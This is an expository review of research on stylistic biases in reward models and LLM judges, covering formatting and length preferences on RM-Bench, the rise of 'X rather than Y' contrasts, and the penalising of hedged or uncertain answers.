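A preference for style does most harm when it makes a wrong answer beat a right one. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests for this. It starts with pairs of right and wrong answers about general chat, programming, math and safety. The original answers are all detailed and use Markdown, the markup behind headings, bold text and lists. A language model then writes two plainer versions of each answer, one detailed but unformatted and one short. The benchmark pairs every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one.

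| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A preference for detail and formatting helps a reward model choose the right answer in the Easy setting and pushes it toward the wrong one in the Hard setting. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same in both, so the gap between a model's two scores indicates how much style affects its choices. Nearly 40 reward models were tested when the benchmark appeared, and even the best struggled to beat chance when style favored the wrong answer.

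Scores have risen a lot since then. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) report results for many models, including these:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 53.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
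| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 15.9 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 15.6 |

RM-Mistral-7B chose the wrong answer in about two-thirds of the Hard comparisons, and BR-RM-Qwen-8B in about a quarter. The best models now do better still. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports only overall scores, which average the three settings, and lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 92.8. That model must have scored at least 78.4 in the Hard setting to reach this average, even if it scored 100 in both Easy and Normal.

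Small differences between published scores mean little. For example, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B has a Hard score of 50.2 in one of the table's two source papers and 56.9 in the other.

Not every recent reward model shows this improvement. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same older Skywork data as the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. It scored 87.6 in the Easy setting and 42.4 in the Hard setting, close to the first-generation Skywork model in the table. The choice of training data thus seems to matter more than the year of training.

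### Evidence that the preferences are limited

Some experiments found that changes in wording had little effect. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that addressed the user's stated needs and one that avoided them. Another language model then paraphrased both answers, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. Across six reward models, accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

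This suggests that the reward models didn't depend on particular phrases in those answers. It is weaker evidence that style didn't affect their scores, because one model had written both answers and another had paraphrased both. If a reward model favored the paraphraser's style, both scores would have risen and the choice between them would have stayed the same. Accuracy could also have stayed stable if some choices changed from right to wrong and about as many changed from wrong to right.

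Ma and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the suitable answer from style alone, using features such as sentence length or the frequency of common function words. None exceeded 65% accuracy, which the team took as evidence that style offered no useful shortcut. But the six reward models averaged only 60% to 68% on the original answers. Style therefore carried enough information to match the weaker reward models, although the classifiers had the advantage of training on similar pairs.

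In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) ran a more direct test, varying one kind of formatting at a time. They measured seven formatting preferences in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B before searching for unfamiliar ones. They had three language models from different companies make minimal edits to each answer, producing one version with the feature and one without, and averaged the difference in reward between the two versions.

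On 512 varied prompts, the reward model favored only bold text. On 64 prompts asking how to do an everyday task, it also strongly favored lists. The results were roughly consistent across the three rewriting models. Favoring lists for instructions may be reasonable, but averaging over both sets of prompts would have made it look like a mild preference for lists on all prompts.

### Why the results differ

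The experiments disagree most clearly about length, and the age of the reward model explains part of the disagreement. Fein and colleagues tested one older reward model and four newer ones on the same solutions. Expanding the solutions raised their scores from the older model but lowered their scores from the newer ones, a difference that must come from the models because the text was identical. The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, which favored longer answers 60% of the time, used Skywork data from before the developers' more recent efforts to correct for style.

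The choice of prompts explains part of the disagreement about lists. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used the same reward model and three rewriters for both sets of prompts, but found a preference for lists only on the how-to questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues' 89.5% figure for structure comes from general questions, so prompts can't explain all of the disagreement.

Their instructions to the rewriting model may explain more of the difference between the two studies' results. They asked GPT-4o to make an answer "more structured", which could lead it to add headings, bold text and lists together. A reward model that gives higher scores for bold text and is unaffected by lists would still score most of those answers higher. The two studies also used different measures. A skew rate counts how often a version scores higher, however narrowly, while an average difference in reward gives more weight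 to large gaps. A feature that slightly raises most scores and sharply lowers a few could have a high skew rate and no average effect.

Some conflicting results come from a single reward model, so differences between models can't explain every conflict. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 21.8 points higher in RM-Bench's Easy setting than in its Hard one, which suggests that it favors detailed and formatted answers. In the math test, the same model was less likely to choose a correct solution after a language model had expanded it. The two results may differ because the reward model rewards informative detail and penalizes padding.

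Another possibility is that rewriting itself lowers the score. RM-Bench's plain answers are rewrites of detailed, formatted ones, and the math test's long solutions are rewrites of short ones. The original style did better in both cases. A rewriting model might introduce mistakes or awkward phrasing that the reward model penalizes, whether it lengthens or shortens the answer. Applying RATE's second rewrite to both sets of answers would help separate these explanations, because every version would then have passed through the rewriting model.

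## Tests of "X rather than Y" and related contrasts

Deleting "not colder air" from the answer about boiling water removes a claim along with the contrast. Researchers who study contrasts have therefore combined preference data, edited sentences, and counts of how often people and chatbots use such phrases.

In the broadest study of this kind, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) traced the phrase "rather than" through papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They then looked for the phrase's source in the data and reward models that developers use to train chatbots.

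### A family of phrases

Zamaraeva and colleagues group contrast constructions by how they reject the alternative:

| Type | Forms |
|---|---|
| Substitution | X rather than Y; X instead of Y; X as opposed to Y |
| Negation | not X but Y; X, not Y |
| Emphatic pivot | not only X but Y; it's not X, it's Y |

The emphatic forms resemble a figure from Greek and Roman rhetoric that Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, identifies as epanorthosis. A speaker returns to something just said to strengthen, soften or withdraw it. For example, Cicero, attacking the conspirator Catiline, says that Catiline is alive, then asks "Lives?" and adds that he even comes into the Senate. Boggia's modern example is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The name fits "rather than" less well, since that phrase often just reports a choice.

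A contrast informs the reader when the rejected alternative is a real possibility. Zamaraeva and colleagues, in the instructions for their readers, give the example of a paper that lists several hardware set-ups, where the writers "use the largest configuration rather than summing across all configurations". Someone repeating the calculation needs to know that. Their invented example of an empty contrast is a method for "producing accurate, reliable results rather than inaccurate, unreliable ones". This contrast adds nothing because nobody would aim for the alternative.

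The same contrast can be useful in one context and empty in another. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" and asked whether the context of each use gives a reason to consider X and whether rejecting X adds information. For example, saying that a computer's bottleneck is not the processor but the disk is useful to someone who has just replaced the processor without any improvement. The contrast is unnecessary if nobody has mentioned the processor or if the answer has already ruled it out.

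Peng and colleagues classified 307 uses of these contrasts by five commercial chatbots. About 46% were needed, 53% were correct but unneeded, and only four uses were wrong. Of 33 uses in human writing, 64% were needed. A language model assigned the labels, and people then reviewed the ones for the chatbots. Two people with training in linguistics agreed on only 77 of 100 cases, so it isn't always clear whether a contrast is needed.

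### Contrasts in preference data

Zamaraeva and colleagues tested whether raters prefer answers that contain these phrases. They used four public datasets. LLM judges made the choices in two of them, and people made the choices in the other two. For each phrase, they used a regression that adjusts for length to estimate an odds ratio, which is the number that the odds of being chosen are multiplied by when an answer contains the phrase.

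| Dataset (who chose) | rather than | instead of | not only X but Y | not X but Y | X, not Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| HelpSteer2 (people) | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| HelpSteer3 (people) | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

An odds ratio of 1.37 means that, of two answers otherwise equally likely to be chosen, the one with "rather than" has a 58% chance. The ratio of 1.24 corresponds to 55%, and 1.09 to 52%. GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback show no preference either way. "Not only X but Y" is the only phrase with an odds ratio above 1 in every dataset.

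The human choices favor "rather than" more than the LLM judges' choices do, but the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, which may explain the gap. Answers with the contrast may also win because of the information it adds. For example, "use a soft brush rather than a wire one" warns the reader about wire brushes, and correcting for length doesn't remove that advantage.

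In the Mandarin data, Peng and colleagues found the contrast in 86 chosen and 75 rejected answers from the Tülu 3 data, or 15% more chosen than rejected. In the data for OLMo 2, another open model, the counts were 253 and 200, or 26.5% more. These differences mostly disappeared after they adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text. The odds ratios were then 0.95 and 1.04, and neither was clearly different from 1. The phrase is so rare in these collections, which hold hundreds of thousands of pairs, that they can't rule out a modest preference in either direction.

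### Deleting the contrast from a sentence

To test the phrase more directly, Zamaraeva and colleagues made minimal pairs from 424 sentences with "rather than" in NLP papers by deleting the phrase and the alternative that followed it. They scored both versions of each sentence with four reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, giving each model the preceding sentence of the paper as a request to continue and the sentence under test as the answer.

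All four gave higher average scores to the original. But the original is also longer and contains more information, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 write a third version, replacing the deleted clause with one of the same length that contained no contrast. The table shows the average differences in score.

| Reward model | Original minus shortened | Plain clause minus shortened | Original minus plain clause | Sentences where the original beat the plain clause |
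|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 70% |

Most of the original's advantage came from having more text. The plain clause alone recovered 70% of the advantage for the smallest model (0.62 of 0.88 points) and 54% for the Llama model. Neither length nor a difference in how positive the sentences sounded explained the remaining advantage, which was between 0.26 and 1.13 points.

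Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.26 predicts that raters would choose the original over the plain version 56% of the time (σ(0.26) = 0.56). The other gaps correspond to 57%, 65% and 76%.

Reward models differ in how widely they spread their scores, and one with a wide spread will show large gaps for almost any edit. The Llama model's gap is four times the smallest Qwen model's, but that doesn't mean its preference for contrasts is four times as strong. The last column of the table doesn't depend on the spread, and it is nearly the same for all four models. The percentages assume that formulas fitted to whole chat answers still work for single sentences from research papers.

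Even with length controlled, the replacement clause differs from the original in content as well as form. For example, the original might say that a method was tested on real patients rather than simulated ones, and the replacement might say that it was tested on real patients in two hospitals. A reward model might prefer the original because the mention of simulation is more relevant than the number of hospitals. One replacement per sentence isn't enough to separate a preference for the contrast from a preference for what the contrast mentions, but several different replacements would help.

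The original sentence also has an advantage because no model has rewritten it, while a new clause may fit awkwardly. Reber and colleagues' film reviews illustrate this advantage. In the 90 sentences from 2019 papers, the original clearly beat the plain clause for only two of the four reward models.

### Keeping the rejected alternative

To keep the content constant, Peng and colleagues changed only the order of the two alternatives, rewriting "not X, but Y" as "Y, not X", and scored both versions with five reward models. To reduce the influence of awkward edits, they also separately analyzed pairs that a language model had rated equal on every general measure of quality.

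In those pairs, three reward models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) scored the original order higher in 73% to 78% of comparisons that weren't ties. ArmoRM did so in 55% and InternLM2 in 36%. Each figure comes from fewer than 70 pairs, and Skywork's scores were tied in 26 of its 67.

This result shows that some reward models favor rejecting X before asserting Y, but it doesn't show that they favor a contrast over a plain statement, because "Y, not X" is also a contrast. Peng and colleagues also compared the original with a version that kept only Y. All five models favored the original in 53% to 69% of untied cases, but deleting X again changes both content and length. The English test controls for length but changes the content, while the Mandarin reordering keeps the content but compares two contrasts.

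The Mandarin study also tests whether preferences depend on the contrast being needed. Two LLM judges compared the versions on a scale where 1 is a strong preference for the original and 0.5 is a tie. When the context gave no reason to reject X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still favored the original over the version with only Y, averaging 0.63. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.52, barely above a tie. A judge that can tell when a contrast is needed should favor it more in those cases, but for both judges, the averages for needed and unneeded contrasts differed by less than 0.01.

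One sentence said that the footballer Lionel Messi's World Cup title was not because he finally won but because he had spent over twenty years earning his redemption. Nobody had suggested that the title was merely about winning. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but chose it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

### How common the contrasts are

"Rather than" has become much more frequent in NLP papers. Zamaraeva and colleagues counted phrases in 4,744 papers from 2019, before researchers commonly wrote with language models, and 1,821 from 2026.

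| Phrase | 2019, per 1,000 words | 2026, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 | 0.201 |
| not X but Y | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| not only X but Y | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| as opposed to | 0.025 | 0.007 |

The rate of "rather than" rose about sevenfold. "X, not Y" probably rose even faster than the table shows, because only 38% of the matches from 2019 were real contrasts, compared with 94% in 2026. When recent GPT models write papers, they use "rather than" even more often than the 2026 papers do.

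These changes don't follow the human preferences closely. HelpSteer3 raters favored "instead of" slightly more than "rather than", yet "instead of" became rarer. "Not only X but Y" was favored in all four datasets but became only modestly more common. If preference training caused these changes, either preferences for these phrases must differ between companies' private data and the public data, or something else in training must determine which phrase a policy adopts.

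Boggia counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y" in human texts and in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. He found that overuse depends on the kind of writing. He also tried instructions and small add-on networks that reduce these contrasts. In the table, a ratio above 1 means Claude used these forms more often than people did.

| Kind of writing | People, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | Ratio | p-value |
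|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Claude used the figure about twice as often as people did in speeches, but about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Boggia suggests that people correct and qualify themselves freely in informal writing, while Claude uses the figure mainly where it sounds persuasive.

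The evidence for both differences is weak. A p-value of 0.03 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. With seven comparisons, a common correction requires a value below about 0.007, and Boggia acknowledges that neither result would meet that threshold. The human speeches also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when orators may have used the figure more or less than speakers do now.

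Counting errors could matter more. Boggia checked an Italian version of his program against hand labels and found that 82% of its matches in model text were real corrections, but only 17% in human text. He didn't check the English version. If it made errors at the same rates, the true figures for informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude, and Claude's apparent underuse would almost disappear. In speeches, the gap would grow to about 2.5 for people and 27 for Claude. The overuse in speeches is therefore more believable than the underuse in informal answers.

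### Why rare annoyance can reach half of all papers

Two of the researchers on the NLP study labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which year or paper each came from. One found 11.5% of the uses from the general 2026 sample annoying, and the other 8.3%. For 2019 the figures were 1.6% and zero. Both had expected recent uses to annoy them, which may have made them quicker to object, but they could judge recent uses more harshly than older ones for this reason only if they could guess the year.

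The two readers seldom disliked the same sentences. At least one disliked 116 of the 2026 uses, but both disliked only 13. In the uses they disliked, the writer tended to praise the chosen alternative and disparage the rejected one. GPT-6-sol rated how favorably each sentence presented its two alternatives, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average gap between the two ratings was 2.2 points for the uses the first reader disliked and 0.9 for those that reader accepted. For the second reader, the gaps were 1.6 and 0.9.

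An annoying use is rare, but a typical 2026 paper offers many chances to meet one. If each use annoys a reader with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that none of the k uses annoys the reader. The median 2026 paper contains six uses, so the chance that at least one annoys the first reader is 1 − 0.885^6, or about 52%. For the second reader, it is 41%. With 20 uses, the first reader's chance is 91%. Zamaraeva and colleagues applied the formula to the actual counts in all the papers and estimated that 51% contain a use that would annoy the first reader, and 42% the second. For 2019 papers, the estimate for the first reader is about 1%.

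The second reader's objections clustered in certain papers, so the assumption of independence is doubtful for that reader. Pairs of annoying uses from the same paper were nearly four times as common as expected by chance. When annoying uses cluster, fewer papers contain one, so 42% is probably too high. The first reader's objections showed no clear clustering.

The reward models seem to favor some of the uses that annoyed the first reader. In three of the four models, deleting the contrast lowered the score more for those uses than for the ones this reader accepted, even after adjusting for the clause's length. There was no clear difference when the uses were grouped by the second reader's labels.

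### The argument from repetition

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit is a side effect of judging answers one pair at a time. A contrast may look careful in a single answer. It becomes a problem only when a reader meets it again and again, and neither raters nor reward models are shown that repetition.

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score over many answers, but it scores each answer alone, so it doesn't penalize a policy for repeating a phrase across answers. Suppose a contrast adds 0.2 to the score of any answer. A policy that uses one in a tenth of its answers gains 0.02 on average, and a policy that uses one in every answer gains 0.2. Direct preference optimization doesn't penalize this repetition either, since it learns from separate pairs of answers.

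A commenter made a similar argument in *Why do LLMs so often say "it's not an X, it's a Y"?* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Good writers use many rhetorical devices, but a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect whether the policy uses many devices or repeats the same few. The policy therefore needs to master only a few. The commenter suggested scoring each answer partly by how much it differs from the policy's other answers.

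The argument is weaker for repetition within one answer, because a rater can see it. Among answers in the OLMo 2 data that used the Mandarin contrast, chosen ones contained it 1.21 times on average and rejected ones 1.36 times. Raters may tolerate one contrast and dislike several, though the numbers are small. A habit that is harmless in a short chat could then become a nuisance in a 7,000-word paper.

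Nobody has yet shown that repetition makes each use more annoying. In the NLP study, uses with another "rather than" nearby were no more annoying than the rest. The first reader felt increasingly irritated as the work went on, but marked about the same share of uses as annoying throughout. These results fit the simpler idea that each additional use is another chance to annoy the reader. However, both readers saw only three sentences at a time, so the study couldn't measure how a whole paper affects someone.

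### The effect of asking for honesty

Raters might also reward a contrast because it sounds honest. Some authors use "rather than" to decline a stronger claim about their own work, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", which Zamaraeva and colleagues call a disavowal. In a separate set of about 400 uses from human and GPT-written papers, disavowals annoyed the first reader 52% of the time and the second reader 21% of the time, compared with 9% and 5% for other uses. None of the uses from 2019 in that set was a disavowal.

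UltraFeedback happens to allow a test of the link with honesty. For each of its 256,000 answers, researchers randomly picked a principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, and added it to the model's instructions. Because the choice was random, a difference in wording between answers for different principles is an effect of the instruction.

An instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, compared with an instruction to be helpful. It lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%, so the models shifted from amplifying claims to correcting them. An instruction to state a level of confidence had no such effect (the odds ratio for "rather than" was 0.85). A general request for honesty therefore seems to encourage contrasts, although expressing uncertainty doesn't require them.

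The answers came from 2023 models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the effect on "rather than" was small. The experiment also changed the instructions given to models that had already been trained, so it did not test whether scoring honest-sounding answers higher during training would have the same effect.

### Other explanations

Promotional writing is one possible source of these contrasts. Boggia points out that web pages used for training include a lot of advertising copy and motivational posts, where lines like "We do not sell products. We build experiences" are common. He hasn't measured how much of the training text is promotional, and he considers human feedback the more important cause. His evidence for that is also indirect, since it relies on an earlier study of overused words such as "delve".

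If web text alone were responsible, models should show the habit before being trained as assistants. Peng and colleagues compared five families of open models before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The Mandarin contrast was more frequent after fine-tuning in all five. But the increase was tiny in some families, and in OLMo 2 it became a decrease when the researchers excluded answers that had been cut off.

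Another explanation is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert describes this as training in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by running a unit test on code, so no reward model is needed. Eryk Salvaggio's *It's not just data, it's post-training* (Cybernetic Forests, 2026) argues that this training reinforces whatever language a model tends to use on the way to a correct answer. People working through a problem often reject one possibility and adopt another, so contrasts could spread this way even if no rater liked them.

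Tülu 3's developers released a version of the model from the end of each training stage, which makes it possible to compare these explanations. Zamaraeva and colleagues asked each version to write papers from the titles and abstracts of real papers, and counted uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words.

| Version | From 45 papers of 2019 | From 46 papers of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.44 |
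| After direct preference optimization | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| After verifiable rewards (final) | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Original papers | 0.07 | 1.11 |

Neither of the later stages produced a consistent increase, which counts against the idea that preference training or verifiable rewards always create the habit. The result is much weaker evidence about commercial models, because the preference data had an odds ratio of only 1.09 for "rather than" and so gave training little to amplify. The papers were also far shorter than requested, and each version's first drafts contained only about two dozen uses in total, too few to detect a modest change.

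The Mandarin results point the other way. Peng and colleagues found that the contrast became more frequent after direct preference optimization in both model families for which they had such a version, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. They used 1,061 shorter prompts and a different phrase, so both studies' findings could be correct. Their adjusted odds ratios showed no clear preference for the contrast in the data used at that stage, so it is hard to say why the rate rose.

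The preference explanation has the most direct support, since human raters and several reward models favor some of these phrases. No study has yet traced such a preference through training to a model that overuses them. Peng and colleagues propose starting from the same model each time, changing only the contrasts in the preference pairs, and repeating the training several times to see whether the overuse appears.

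## Tests of confident and hedged wording

A hedge helps readers when an answer is doubtful but is a distraction otherwise. Researchers therefore need to know which answers are right before they can judge whether a reward model scores hedges sensibly. Most use questions with known answers, write each answer with and without a hedge, and compare the scores.

### The order the scores should follow

The ordering that Fein and colleagues propose, from correct and direct at the top to wrong and direct at the bottom, amounts to three requirements, each with its exceptions:

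- A correct answer should score at least as high without a hedge as with one, because the hedge sends the reader off to check something that was right. This doesn't hold when the evidence is truly uncertain. A forecaster who promises rain and turns out to be right hasn't given a better forecast than one who put the chance at 70%.
- Of two hedged answers, the correct one should score at least as high as the wrong one. This is hard to dispute, since only the truth of the answers differs, but a reward model can comply only if it can tell which answer is correct.
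- A wrong answer should score at least as high with a hedge as without one, because the hedge gives the reader a reason to check. If a chatbot hedges everything, though, the warning carries no information and deserves no credit.

Together, these requirements imply that a correct hedged answer should score higher than a wrong direct one. This ordering applies only to reward models capable of the task. A model that can't identify the right answer has no basis for favoring directness, and it might reasonably score the hedged version of every answer higher.

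### Hedged answers in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models they had used for long and short math solutions. The questions covered school math, academic subjects, general reasoning, and facts with plausible wrong answers. The direct version of each answer was "The answer is X", and the hedged version was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

The first two columns of figures below are averages over the four sets of questions. A reward model that followed the ordering would score close to 100% in both. The last column shows how much less often each model chose the correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.

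| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

All five models usually gave the higher score to the direct version of a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. The last model in the table led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, yet it scored hedged correct answers below wrong ones more often than not. The older DeBERTa model lost the least, falling 9.4 points to 40%, but its accuracy was about 50%, or chance, even when both answers were direct.

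The one exception was the AllenAI model, which favored the hedged version of wrong answers 62.6% of the time on the factual questions. It preferred the direct version of a correct answer 85% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly, but only 24% of the time when it had ranked them wrongly. That is close to what a developer would want, because direct wording scored higher mainly where the model could identify the answer. On the math questions, the Skywork Llama model preferred the direct version of the correct answer essentially every time, whether or not it had ranked the options correctly.

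The test used only one hedge, and a rather strong one. "Probably" might lower an answer's score less, and "I'm not entirely sure" sounds odd before the result of a simple sum. The hedge also adds seven words, and the newer reward models had penalized padding in the math test, so part of the penalty may be for length. Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty by editing the models' internal representations, which suggests that the models represent hedging as a fairly simple feature.

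### Labels that state a level of confidence

In a separate test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each correct answer and noted which label produced the highest score. They also recorded whether the reward model ranked the unlabeled answer above the alternatives. If a reward model's scores reflected its own ability, "high" would score best on the correct answers it ranked first, and "low" on those it ranked below a wrong one. The correlation between the best-scoring label and the unlabeled ranking would be close to 1.

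The actual correlations were 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model, 0.27 for AllenAI's, 0.18 and 0.07 for the larger and smaller Qwen models, and 0.00 for DeBERTa. Skywork's Llama model had the highest correlation but also the second-largest penalty for hedges, so a reward model can respond somewhat sensibly to an explicit label and still give lower scores to doubt expressed in ordinary words. The correlation also doesn't measure how often a model favored "high" overall, so even a model with a respectable correlation could favor that label heavily.

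### Where the dislike of hedges was first found

Researchers first suspected that the preference for confident wording came from human raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the answers for factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

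| Instruction to the model | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious answers more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers less than a tenth as often. They thought the least accurate answers, the assertive ones, were the most accurate. The cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' labels aren't unbiased either, since the researchers knew the hypothesis, but that alone could hardly explain a tenfold gap.

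Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68. This figure is harder to interpret because, as Hosking and colleagues point out, people may find good answers more assertive. The rating form also used the heading "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a persuasive answer is almost by definition a good one.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets for hedges and for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", to test whether raters like confidence or dislike doubt. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatically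 confident ones. The raters disliked hedging but did not prefer emphatic confidence to plain statements. As with other counts from preference data, the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways.

They then tested a reward model trained on these datasets, the same DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues later used. Every question was about the capital of a country, and each answer was only an opening, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Length can't explain the difference between confident and hedged openings, as both add words to a plain answer.

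Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means a predicted 99.7% preference for the plain one, which is far more lopsided than the raters' choices. But the openings contained no answer, and a reward model has seldom seen such fragments in training. When Fein and colleagues tested whole sentences, this model preferred the direct version of a wrong answer only about two-thirds of the time. That figure is probably the better guide to what happens in training.

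Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how numerical confidence affects a model's preferences. They added instructions to state a confidence from 0 to 10 and attached random confidence scores to existing answers from RewardBench, a test made of chosen and rejected answers. They then checked whether the reward model ArmoRM and a model trained with direct preference optimization preferred the same answer with a high score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). Both models consistently favored the high score, even on rejected answers. When the rejected answer had a high score and the chosen answer had a low one, both models picked the rejected answer much more often than before.

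Leng and colleagues compared high confidence scores only with low ones, so their result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a plain statement does best. The instructions asked for a confidence score, so the models weren't reacting to an unexpected addition. Leng and colleagues proposed that the bias toward high scores explains why chatbots became more overconfident after preference training.

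### Hedges and LLM judges

LLM judges have a similar bias, even when they are given the right answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o add common hedges or expressions of certainty to answers that people had already marked right or wrong. Each judge read the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, then decided whether that version was correct. The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

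| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Larger judges were generally steadier, but GPT-4o still rejected about a fifth of the correct answers because of a hedge. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more lenient toward hedged answers in this task. But when it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3% if only the correct one was hedged. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and the small Llama model's from 77.0% to 46.8%.

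A judge model's sensitivity to hedges can depend on the task. Llama 3 70B hardly reacted to them in the marking task. When it compared answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time, but adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers lowered this to 22.8%.

People did better in the marking task. Nine annotators, in three groups of three, each marked 100 answers with the reference answer at hand. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The raters in Zhou and colleagues' data disliked hedges, but their task was different. Someone who has the right answer and only has to mark another one as right or wrong can ignore its tone. Raters who compare chatbot answers usually have no reference and can choose for any reason. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were between these two cases because they had to look up the facts themselves,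 and tone affected them a great deal.

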